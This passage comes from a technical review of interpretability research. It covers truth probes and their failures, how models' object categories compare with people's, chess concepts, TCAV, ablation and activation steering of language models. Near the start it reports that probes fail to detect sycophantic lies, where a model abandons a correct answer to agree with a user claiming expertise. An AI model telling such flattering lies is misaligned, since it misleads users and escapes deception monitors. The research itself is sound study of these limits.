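Other changes still cause probes to fail. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "exactly two of these cities are in Germany". A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the layer contained the information, but in a different direction. Even asking the model whether a simple fact was correct, instead of just presenting it, produced a truth direction almost at right angles to the original direction.

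Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements by adding typos, reversing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish, then trained new probes on the altered versions. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, but performance fell as the text became less like the model's training data. The same happened in all ten models they tested. Because they retrained the probes, the drop cannot be due to an old direction failing to transfer, but automatic translation can also introduce errors.

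Lying is another difficult case. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

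The probes did no better when the user had asked for false statements. In this test, the researchers labeled a true statement as the lie because it went against what the user expected. A truth detector would have scored close to 0 on these reversed labels and an honesty detector close to 1, so the probes were not reliably measuring either truth or honesty.

A probe trained on all the collections together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has both general and specialised truth directions, and that a narrow training set recovers a mixture of the two. This fits the data, but success on the collections used for training is limited evidence that the probe would work on a new one. Pushing the model along the general direction made its answers slightly worse, while pushing it along the specialised directions made it more confident in correct answers. The general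 direction may be a summary that is useful to the probe but that the model doesn't use.

### True or commonly asserted

Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection would apply even to a probe with perfect accuracy on negation. To label examples reliably, people have to choose statements whose truth is uncontroversial. Such statements also tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify and printed in textbooks, so a probe could separate the examples by any of these properties instead of by truth. If the labels include a common mistake, a probe for common belief would score higher than a probe for truth.

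Doing without labels doesn't help. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, gives a probe a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and minimises

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. A probe for "true and commonly believed" can satisfy both terms, because the probabilities of any property and its opposite add up to 1. In Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments, the method often found a simpler property, such as whether the statement contained "not". In the last layer, it gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.97 and those with "not" an average of 0.04. It told true statements from false ones with 55% accuracy.

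Historical beliefs offer a test of the objection. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared falsehoods that people once accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether carries light, with falsehoods on the same topics that people of the time would have rejected. Even when Llama-3.3-70B was playing a historical figure, a truth probe gave the two groups similar scores. The direction that separated the groups was almost at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. This is good evidence that the probe wasn't measuring whether anyone had ever believed a statement, but weaker evidence about today's popular misconceptions, since few people now assert that the aether exists. Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that the probe may partly track how likely or coherent a statement is.

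Haller and colleagues tested modern misconceptions using a collection called TruthfulQA. A nonlinear probe trained on it had an AUROC of at least 0.75, so the activations seem to distinguish truth from popularity to some extent. But this doesn't show that a direction fitted to simple facts would make the same distinction.

Truth probes also track what a model has absorbed, whether or not it is correct. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers implanted false facts by training models on invented documents or by putting the claims in the prompt. On multiple-choice questions, truth probes mostly marked the false facts as true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that such probes detect the model's own judgement, and finds that their scores help predict when a model will retract a wrong answer. Tracking the model's judgement is a failure if the goal is to find false claims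 about the world, but it is much closer to what someone needs to tell whether a model is contradicting its own information.

A score between "true" and "false" can be misleading because, as *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a two-way probe has to place every statement on one side or the other, including claims about things the model has never encountered. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) reports more favourable results from testing four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein had proposed for belief-like representations. In large models, probes distinguished true from false statements well, and shifting activations along the probe directions reliably changed behaviour. Training on diverse data gave consistent directions across subjects, but logical coherence was only moderate.

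Together, these results support the existence of a truth signal that reflects more than which words usually occur together or what people once believed. The signal is limited because it depends on what the model learned, the wording, and the kind of statement. A probe fitted to facts about cities therefore needs separate evidence before anyone treats it as a lie detector.

### Checks that expose a correlate

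- Compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the surface of the input. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), a probe distinguished coherent from incoherent statements with 79% balanced accuracy. Text length reached 54%, and word and character patterns about 50%.
- Keep every version of an example on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the probe can recognise a reworded statement without detecting the concept.
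- List the likely correlates and collect cases that separate each one from the concept, such as horses without grass and grass without horses. Report the score for each group, because an average over typical cases hides the failures.
- Include cases in which the correlate points the wrong way. An AUROC near 0 on negated statements reveals much more about what a probe has learned than one near 0.5.
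- Train a second probe on the first one's false positives. If it detects the real concept almost as well, examine what those false positives have in common.
- Test on examples from another source. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data to teach it to recognise AI writing. Its judgements improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages they ranked human and AI writing the wrong way round.

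## How categories inside models compare with people's

The tests described so far examine one concept at a time. A model could have a good dog detector and still place dogs closer to rugs than to fish, whereas most people would group dogs and fish as animals. To compare whole systems of categories, researchers ask people and models which things are alike, then work out which properties explain the answers.

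### The odd-one-out task

A person sees three pictures, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car, and picks the one least like the other two. Picking the flamingo pairs the suit with the car. The similarity of two objects is the fraction of their shared triplets in which people pair them. The third object affects which shared traits matter. A suit and a car are both manufactured, which sets them apart from a flamingo but not from a shirt.

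Most of this work uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), an early study of this kind, used 1.45 million choices, and the collection has since grown to 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people. There are 1.06 billion possible triplets, so any given pair of objects appears in only about eight of those collected. That is too few to measure each similarity directly, so researchers fit a model with far fewer unknowns. It gives each object a list of weights x, one per dimension, and predicts the chance that people will pair objects i and j when the third object is k:

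P(i with j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

Fitting adjusts the weights to make people's choices as probable as possible. The weights can't be negative, so one dimension can't cancel another, and a penalty pushes most of them to zero. Methods such as *VICE* (2022) start with more dimensions than they need and discard those where almost every object's weight is near zero. People then name each remaining dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights.

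Here is an invented example with two dimensions, "animal" and "red".

| | Person | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Red parrot (animal, red) | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Grey dog | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Fire engine | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Chance of pairing the parrot with the dog | 87% | 5% |
| Chance of pairing the parrot with the fire engine | 12% | 94% |

Both systems have the same dimensions and differ only in the weights, but they give opposite answers. People also differ from one another. When many people judge the same triplet, they agree on about 67% of choices, compared with 33% by chance, so a model is unlikely to predict individual answers with much more than 67% accuracy.

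### What image networks go by

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared VGG-16 with people on the task of picking the two most similar objects out of three. They ran 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects through the network and recorded the activations in its second-to-last layer. For each triplet, they took the pair whose activation vectors had the largest dot product as the network's choice. They fitted 70 dimensions to 20 million of these choices and 68 to the human choices.

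Raters who didn't know where a dimension came from judged whether it was semantic, like "food", or visual, like "round" or "green". The human dimensions were mainly semantic, while the network's were mainly visual or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. It was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from captions.

The parts of an image that influenced one of the network's dimensions usually fitted that dimension's name, as did images generated to score highly on it. But Mahner and colleagues found that the network's dimensions only partly matched the human ones. The best-matched pairs had a correlation of 0.80, the correlations fell steadily across the remaining pairs, and the correlation between the two full sets of similarities was 0.55. The network's "animal" dimension gave some animals very low values and gave high values to cages and mesh, perhaps because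 animals often appear behind them in photographs.

The researchers also removed dimensions one at a time from the fitted models to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network chose the same object, but different dimensions mattered most. Their categories can therefore differ more than their matching answers suggest.

The comparison may also understate what the network has learned. VGG-16 wasn't trained to judge similarity, and the dot product counts each neuron at whatever scale training gave it, so information about animals could be present but have little influence on the total. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that a linear transformation fitted to one set of human judgements substantially improved the match with two other sets. A linear transformation can't add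 information, so part of the mismatch must come from how strongly the network weights what it already represents.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

The mismatch also depends on how broad the comparison is. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) collected odd-one-out judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. Some triplets showed broadly different things, some showed things within one category, and some had two pictures from one category and one from another. The researchers then retrained several vision models to match human judgements.

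| Triplets | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70% to over 90% | up to 93% | 89% |

The best models were already as good as people at spotting the picture from a different category, but one ordinary classifier was barely better than chance on broad comparisons. This fits its training, which rewards it for telling a dog from a cat but not particularly for placing a dog nearer to a fish than to a rug.

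The human agreement figure compares one person's answers with the majority answer among the others, and the retrained models are also scored against the majority. A model that always gave the most popular answer would score 100%, although no person matches the majority every time. Scoring above the level of human agreement therefore doesn't mean that the models judge similarity better than people do.

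The retraining had four steps:

1. Take a large vision model and fit a linear transformation, x′ = Wx + b, that makes its similarities predict human choices on THINGS. A penalty keeps W close to a simple rescaling, which preserves fine distinctions.
2. Use this "teacher" to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters, then draw triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
3. Calculate how likely the teacher is to choose each possible pair.
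4. Train other vision models until their own similarities give roughly the same probabilities.

The teacher model matched 61.7% of human choices on the THINGS dataset, close to the limit set by disagreement among people. Before retraining, one model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but afterwards it placed them closer to other animals. The retrained models also became less certain on the triplets that took people longest to answer.

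With only one labelled example per category, the new arrangement improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On a collection of natural photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. A feature layer organised more like human categories can evidently make a new concept easier to learn from few examples. But a probe trained on many labelled examples may gain much less, since its training can reweight the neurons.

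Two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well on these triplets as the better vision models did before retraining, so adding language had not removed the problem. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that a perfect match with human similarity judgements may not be desirable, because those judgements may vary between individuals and cultures and contain contradictions.

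### Dimensions without a human counterpart

In a larger study, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) separated the dimensions that many networks share from those specific to one. They derived 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models, matched the dimensions of every pair of models, and scored each dimension by how consistently it recurred. They then showed people the 64 images with the highest weights on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and asked what the images had in common.

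People could find nothing in common for 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% were at least partly semantic. The shared half of a model's dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better than the other half, with 42% accuracy against 37%. Both figures are well below the 67% rate at which people agree with one another.

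Removing an uninterpretable dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing a shared one. Describing a vision model only by its interpretable dimensions therefore leaves out a substantial part of how it arranges images. The study covers everyday objects and fits only dimensions that add together, so another method might find meanings in some of the uninterpretable dimensions.

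### Objects in language models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the odd-one-out test directly to two language models, using the same 4.7 million triplets. GPT-3.5 received short written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. They fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices.

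| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices predicted by the 66 dimensions | 57% | 63% | 64% |
| Limit set by inconsistent answers | 65% | 74% | 67% |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83% | 78% | 87% |
| Dimensions that closely match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |

A close match here means a correlation above 0.4, which is a fairly generous standard. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology. The models divided some categories more finely than people did, with separate dimensions for vegetables, livestock and headwear. People had dimensions for red, white and black that neither model had. The experiment's design partly caused this gap for GPT-3.5, which received only general descriptions of each object that often didn't mention its colour in the photograph. Gemini received the photographs but still had no dimensions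 for particular colours.

Unlike the image networks, which relied too much on appearance, these language models relied on it too little. Models can still learn much of the structure of human concepts from text alone. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people's similarity judgements about images and about sentences follow much the same structure, and that models based on language models fit that structure best. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), researchers had language models infer concepts from descriptions, and the resulting representations predicted human judgements well.

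A model's answers are indirect evidence about its features, because human-like answers don't guarantee that any particular layer has human-like categories. Du and colleagues compared similarities based on two open models' choices with similarities calculated from their activations. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's choices matched human similarities much better (0.70) than its activations did (0.42). Those activations came from the part of the model that processes images, before the language layers, so the language layers could have produced the more human-like arrangement.

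GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 are also several generations old. A successor study by some of the same researchers, *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026), used the human dimensions to train a multimodal model. For each triplet, the researchers identified the dimension that best explained the human choice and turned it into a written reason for the model to learn from. After training, the model's choices were more consistent with people's, and its internal representations were closer to patterns in human brain scans.

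### Typical and untypical members

Human categories also have an internal structure. People regard a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch measured such differences in the 1970s by asking people to rate how good an example of its category each item was. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Chen Shani, Dan Jurafsky, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv compared language models with ratings from three classic studies, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories.

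Researchers took the vector that each model assigns to a word and grouped the vectors with k-means, a standard clustering method. The clusters matched human categories well above chance in all the models. BERT, an older model, often did better than far larger ones. To test typicality, the researchers checked whether words such as "robin" were closer to "bird" than words such as "penguin" were. The correlations with human ratings were weak.

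Shani and colleagues also measured how economically each system groups things. For N items divided into groups, they added two quantities:

cost = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits needed to say which group an item belongs to, which is 1 bit for two equal groups and 2 bits for four. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, and β sets how much weight distortion gets. The weighted sum of the two was lower for the models' clusters than for the human categories. The researchers concluded that language models favour compression, while people preserve distinctions that are useful in context.

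People's categories come as lists of words without distances, so calculating their distortion requires vectors from a model. Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with a robin at 0, a penguin at 4, a salmon at 5 and a trout at 6. The human grouping into birds and fish has a complexity of 1 bit and a distortion of 2.1. Grouping the penguin with the fish has a complexity of 0.8 bits and a distortion of 0.5. K-means searches for groups with low distortion, so it will favour the second grouping. With the same number of groups, human categories can hardly score better than k-means when distance is measured in the model's own space. The size of the gap still shows how far that space departs from human categories, but it is weak evidence that people compress less.

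Research on colour words suggests that people can compress very efficiently when the distances between colours are based on human perception. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes work by Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues on how different languages divide up colours. The divisions come close to the theoretical optimum for communicating colours accurately with a given number of terms. Adding a term shifts the best boundaries for all of them. Räz suggests that concepts in a network may depend on one another in a similar way, so what counts as "orange" inside a model could depend on whether it also has to represent "red".

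The typicality result is also narrower than it first appears. The main analysis used the vectors that a model looks up for each word before its layers do any processing. At that point, the vector for "bird" is the same whether the word refers to a live animal or to meat. A poor match there doesn't rule out a better one in later layers or in the model's answers to a direct question. But it is a reason not to use distance from a category's name to judge how clear an example something is. If "deception" worked like "bird", a detector could separate deceptive cases from others fairly well but rank them from most to least clear in an order that people would find odd.

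### Chess concepts

People have studied chess for centuries, so researchers can compare a network's chess concepts with theirs. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, given only the rules. Any resemblance between its concepts and human ones therefore can't come from text or labels written by people.

In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested AlphaZero's network for concepts such as material balance, king safety and the threat of checkmate. They took many of the definitions from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose evaluation people had written by hand. They fitted linear probes to each layer at successive points in training and found that many of the concepts became readable as the network improved. The evidence is stronger for a threat of checkmate, which depends on how the pieces interact, than for material, which a probe could calculate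 from the input as a weighted count of the pieces on the board.

To look for concepts that people lack, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse alternative. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the two lines, they looked for a vector v, with few nonzero entries, such that

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

across many positions. They kept a vector only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero to choose better moves in new positions. They also required it to fit activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from games between strong human players, as a sign that it was new to people.

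Four grandmasters then tried chess puzzles based on these vectors, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same vectors. All four did better on the new puzzles. The group was too small to rule out practice or luck, and the grandmasters may have learned something related to a vector instead of the concept itself. Still, few experiments have tried to turn a feature without a human name into something people can use.

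### What it takes to have a concept

Whether AlphaZero has a concept of king safety depends partly on what having a concept requires. Räz deliberately requires only certain abilities, not consciousness or mental states. One is to respond to the things the concept applies to, which philosophers call its extension. Another is to represent some of the concept's meaning, such as the fact that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Räz thinks networks do some of both, because features such as fur and paws can help identify several different animals.

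Räz questions how anyone can tell which concept a network has. People identify a feature's concept from a limited set of examples, and more than one concept always fits them. Where people see airplanes, a network may be responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars. If researchers choose from a fixed list of concepts, even the best match may be wrong. Räz therefore argues that saying a network has learned "airplane" requires human interpretation. He recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses and testing them on artificial data in which the parts of each object are also labeled.

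The "animal" dimension in VGG-16 supports his view. People named it sensibly from its top images, and two further methods seemed to confirm the name. The cages appeared only when the researchers compared it with the human dimension across many objects. Combining methods therefore also calls for caution, because several can miss the same problem. The odd-one-out task avoids a fixed list because its dimensions come from choices, but people still name them.

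The chess experiment suggests that a network's ability can be tested without settling on a human description of it. Researchers did not have to name Schut's vectors to test whether a weaker network could learn from them. They would need to interpret the ability, however, to claim that it is the same as one people have.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) holds that part of a network represents a concept if it activates on instances of that concept, and if removing or changing that part also removes or changes the concept's effect on the network's predictions. A concept counts as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, but not in single units.

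As evidence that networks learn human concepts, Freiesleben cites transfer learning, in which people reuse much of a trained network for a new task. This would fail if the network had learned only accidental features of its original data. As evidence that networks also learn non-human concepts, he cites adversarial examples. The evidence on object similarity fits this mixed picture, though a dimension people can't name may not be a single concept at all. Schut's vectors are better candidates for non-human concepts because they improved play in new positions. Under Freiesleben's definition, they could stop being non-human if the grandmasters learned to use them and explain them to others.

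Most of the studies in this section meet only the first half of his test. Mahner and colleagues, for example, removed dimensions from the model they had fitted to the choices, not from VGG-16 itself.

Freiesleben's case against single units rests on other evidence, including the low overlap scores in Network Dissection and the fact that as many as 37 units in one network share the label "airplane". He also notes that removing units usually does limited damage. The ski-resort units in VGG-16 are an exception, but that result is evidence for small groups of units over single ones, which is compatible with his conclusion. His paper predates the 2026 work on neurons in language models, which makes a stronger case for individual neurons than the evidence he reviewed.

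Odd-one-out comparisons between activations can't show whether individual neurons match human concepts. They depend only on dot products or distances between activation vectors, which stay the same when a layer is rotated. A network in which every neuron matched a human concept would therefore give the same results as a rotated copy in which none did.

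## Testing whether the network uses a feature, and steering with it

Similarity judgements show how a network arranges things, but not whether its output depends on that arrangement. Much of what people can read from a layer may have no effect on the output. For example, the last step in VGG-16 is a matrix that turns 4,096 activations into 365 scene scores. There are therefore at least 4,096 − 365 = 3,731 independent directions along which the activations can change without changing any score. A probe trained on the same activations can still read a concept from those directions.

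The weakest test of whether a concept's direction affects the output is to calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change along that direction. Stronger tests involve removing the feature, or adding more of it, and measuring how the output changes.

### Small changes along a direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors together with a test called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Suppose someone wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score. Let v be the vector for "striped", h the layer's activations on a photograph, and g(h) the zebra score that the later layers compute from h. The slope of the score along v is

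S = ∇g(h) · v

and the TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this slope is positive:

TCAV = (zebra photographs with S > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

A high score can arise by chance. If g is linear, as in the last step of a classifier, ∇g is the same for every photograph, so even a random vector scores either 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore refitted each vector, typically 500 times, against different random counterexamples. They accepted a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5 on average. This check ruled out a misleading result that "dotted" was important for zebras in one layer. The concepts that passed included red for fire engines and "female" for aprons, an undesirable association.

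The TCAV paper also tested the method on networks whose reliance on a cue could be measured. The researchers trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. Heatmaps of important pixels were much less helpful. Fifty people who studied them identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

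In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm had a high TCAV score for grade 1, although doctors associate it with a higher grade. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the score suggested a plausible cause.

TCAV counts the sign of each slope and ignores its size, so a concept that barely affects the zebra score can still get the maximum TCAV score of 1. The result also depends on the examples. appliedAI TransferLab points out in an explainer on the method that a vector for "male" could easily become one for "person in a suit" if the counterexamples are poorly chosen.

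### Removing units

Ablation, which means forcing a unit to a fixed value such as zero, measures an actual change in the output. Researchers have used it to ask whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this preference with an index:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

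Here m₁ is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most, and m₂ is its average over all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes.

Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were no more important than the rest. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. The researchers concluded that a network may not need such units to perform well.

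Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. With 365 equally common classes, a 50-point drop on one class lowers the average by less than 0.14 points.

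More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, and removing selective units tended to cause the largest single-class drops. Taking the largest of 365 drops exaggerates the damage somewhat, but the affected classes usually matched the images that activated the unit. It is less certain how strongly selectivity is related to these drops. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.22 between selectivity and the largest single-class drop, and many selective units mattered little to any class.

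Groups of units have clearer effects. Bau and colleagues removed the units most important for ski resorts, then tried the reverse and kept only the top 20 of the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. Accuracy on ski resorts fell by only 3.7 points, to 77.7%, while accuracy across all scene types fell to 2.1%. They also found that the units that best matched a concept were those that mattered to many classes.

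Ablation can also miss a feature that the network does use. If two units carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both would be disastrous. And removing a unit from a finished network can't show whether the network could have learned to manage without it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided both problems by changing the training instead. They used the loss

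cross-entropy − α × average selectivity

where a negative α penalises selective units and a positive one rewards them. On CIFAR-10, they could cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and to almost zero for a loss of about 2 points. On another image collection, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

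These results are compatible with the damage from removing the bed unit, because a network trained in the ordinary way may rely on a selective unit even though a different network could solve the task without one. The importance of selective units may also change during training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing them did more damage early on than later.

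Class selectivity is also a poor measure of how well a unit matches a human concept. Four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are furry animals: cats, deer, dogs and horses. A perfect fur detector that responds equally to all four, and to nothing else, has m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 3/9, so its selectivity is only 0.5. Training against selectivity would penalise this unit less than one that responds to a single class. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether networks need detectors for concepts that several classes share.

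### Reading and writing directions

Adding a feature tests whether later layers respond to it, but this requires choosing the right direction. The best direction for detecting a concept is often the wrong one to add. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its activation vector is

h = c·(1, 0) + n·(1, 1) = (c + n, n)

where c is the strength of the concept and n is a nuisance, such as the brightness of the picture. The direction (1, −1) reads the concept perfectly, because

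h · (1, −1) = (c + n) − n = c

Adding this direction to the activations gives (c + n + 1, n − 1). The difference between the neurons, which represents the concept, rises from c to c + 2, and the second neuron, which represents the nuisance, falls from n to n − 1. To raise the concept alone, we have to add the direction along which the network writes it, (1, 0). That direction is a poor detector of the concept because its reading, c + n, also rises with brightness.

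Removing the concept without changing the nuisance requires both directions, (1, −1) to read c and (1, 0) to subtract it. Subtracting c·(1, 0) leaves (n, n). The common shortcut of deleting everything along the reading direction leaves (n + c/2, n + c/2), which removes the concept but changes the nuisance.

The same mistake can make TCAV scores misleading. Suppose a class score equals −n, so it doesn't depend on the concept. Its slope along (1, 0) is correctly zero, but its slope along (1, −1) is positive for every input, which gives a TCAV score of 1, the maximum. Refitting the vector may not reveal the error, because each new fit can land near the same reading direction.

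Doumanoglou and colleagues call these the decoding and encoding directions, and their 2025 method learns them in pairs. The decoding direction finds where in an image the concept is present, and the encoding direction predicts how the output would change if there were more of it. Multiplying the two results estimates how much the concept in each region contributed to a class score. For a known reading z = r · h, they use an existing formula to estimate the writing direction:

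s = cov(h, z) / var(z)

In the example, this gives (1, 0) as long as c and n vary independently. If they don't, for example because horses usually appear with grass, the estimate includes part of the nuisance. Replacing z with a label of 1 or 0 turns the formula into the difference of means. This helps explain why the difference of means was much better than logistic regression at shifting LLaMA-2-13B's judgements of truth.

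### Switching objects on and off

Some of the clearest early demonstrations came from image generators. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, includes a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked for units whose activation maps matched objects in the finished pictures, then forced groups of units on and off. They measured the average causal effect of a group on trees, for example, as

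effect = average tree area with the units on − average tree area with them off

after dividing by how common trees are. Units chosen for this effect removed more trees than units chosen for their overlap with trees, so the best match to an object isn't always its main cause.

Removing a group of 20 units, out of 512, erased most of the people, curtains or windows from pictures of conference rooms. Tables and chairs only became smaller or fewer. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room. When they removed tree units from pictures of churches, the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

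Inserting objects depended even more on context. Activating the same door units produced doors whose size and style suited the building, but almost never produced one in the sky or on a tree. Later layers evidently suppressed the signal there, so an intervention that fails in one setting may still work in another.

The method also let a person find, in about ten minutes, 20 units that were active on visible flaws. When the researchers switched these units off, people judged the pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when 20 random units were switched off.

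### Steering language models

Steering a language model usually means adding α·v to its activations at every token, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering and detection on the same 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models. Most methods learned each concept from 144 synthetic examples. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was.

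The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best steering strength for each concept, then tested that strength on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of finetuning | | 0.615 |
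| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | |

The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well, as one would expect if it had found reading directions. Choosing dictionary features by their AUROC likewise greatly improved detection but not steering. ReFT-r1, which the researchers introduced, trains a single direction to both detect and steer, and it steered far better than either the probe or the dictionary features. Counting words did almost as well at detection, as it had with the synthetic stories.

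Prompting did best at steering, probably because these models had already been trained to follow instructions. Prompting doesn't require finding a feature, so its success isn't evidence that the features match human concepts. The low scores for dictionary features also don't show that the dictionaries lacked the right features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to choose and name the features more carefully, and got close to LoRA's result on the same benchmark. Scherbakov and colleagues' steering scores of 1.18 to 1.27, on a similar scale, also suggest that the difference of means can do much better with other models and data.

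A broader comparison from October 2026 still favours prompting. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two sizes of Gemma-2. They measured how well each method expressed the concept and how it affected fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Any method that changed the activations and expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. That ranking depends partly on how one weighs the side effects, and both models date from 2024.

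Steering can still be useful when someone wants a stronger effect than a prompt gives, or wants to adjust the strength continuously. One learned method raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures. When prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the steered answers often expressed the concept as well as they did in English, but they were less fluent and less relevant.

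### How accurate the direction has to be

A steering direction can work without matching the concept exactly. Suppose its cosine similarity with the true writing direction is ρ. To move the activations a given distance along the writing direction, the push must be 1/ρ times that distance, and it also moves them perpendicular to the writing direction by √(1 − ρ²)/ρ times that distance.

| Cosine | Length of push needed | Sideways movement |
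|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.66 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

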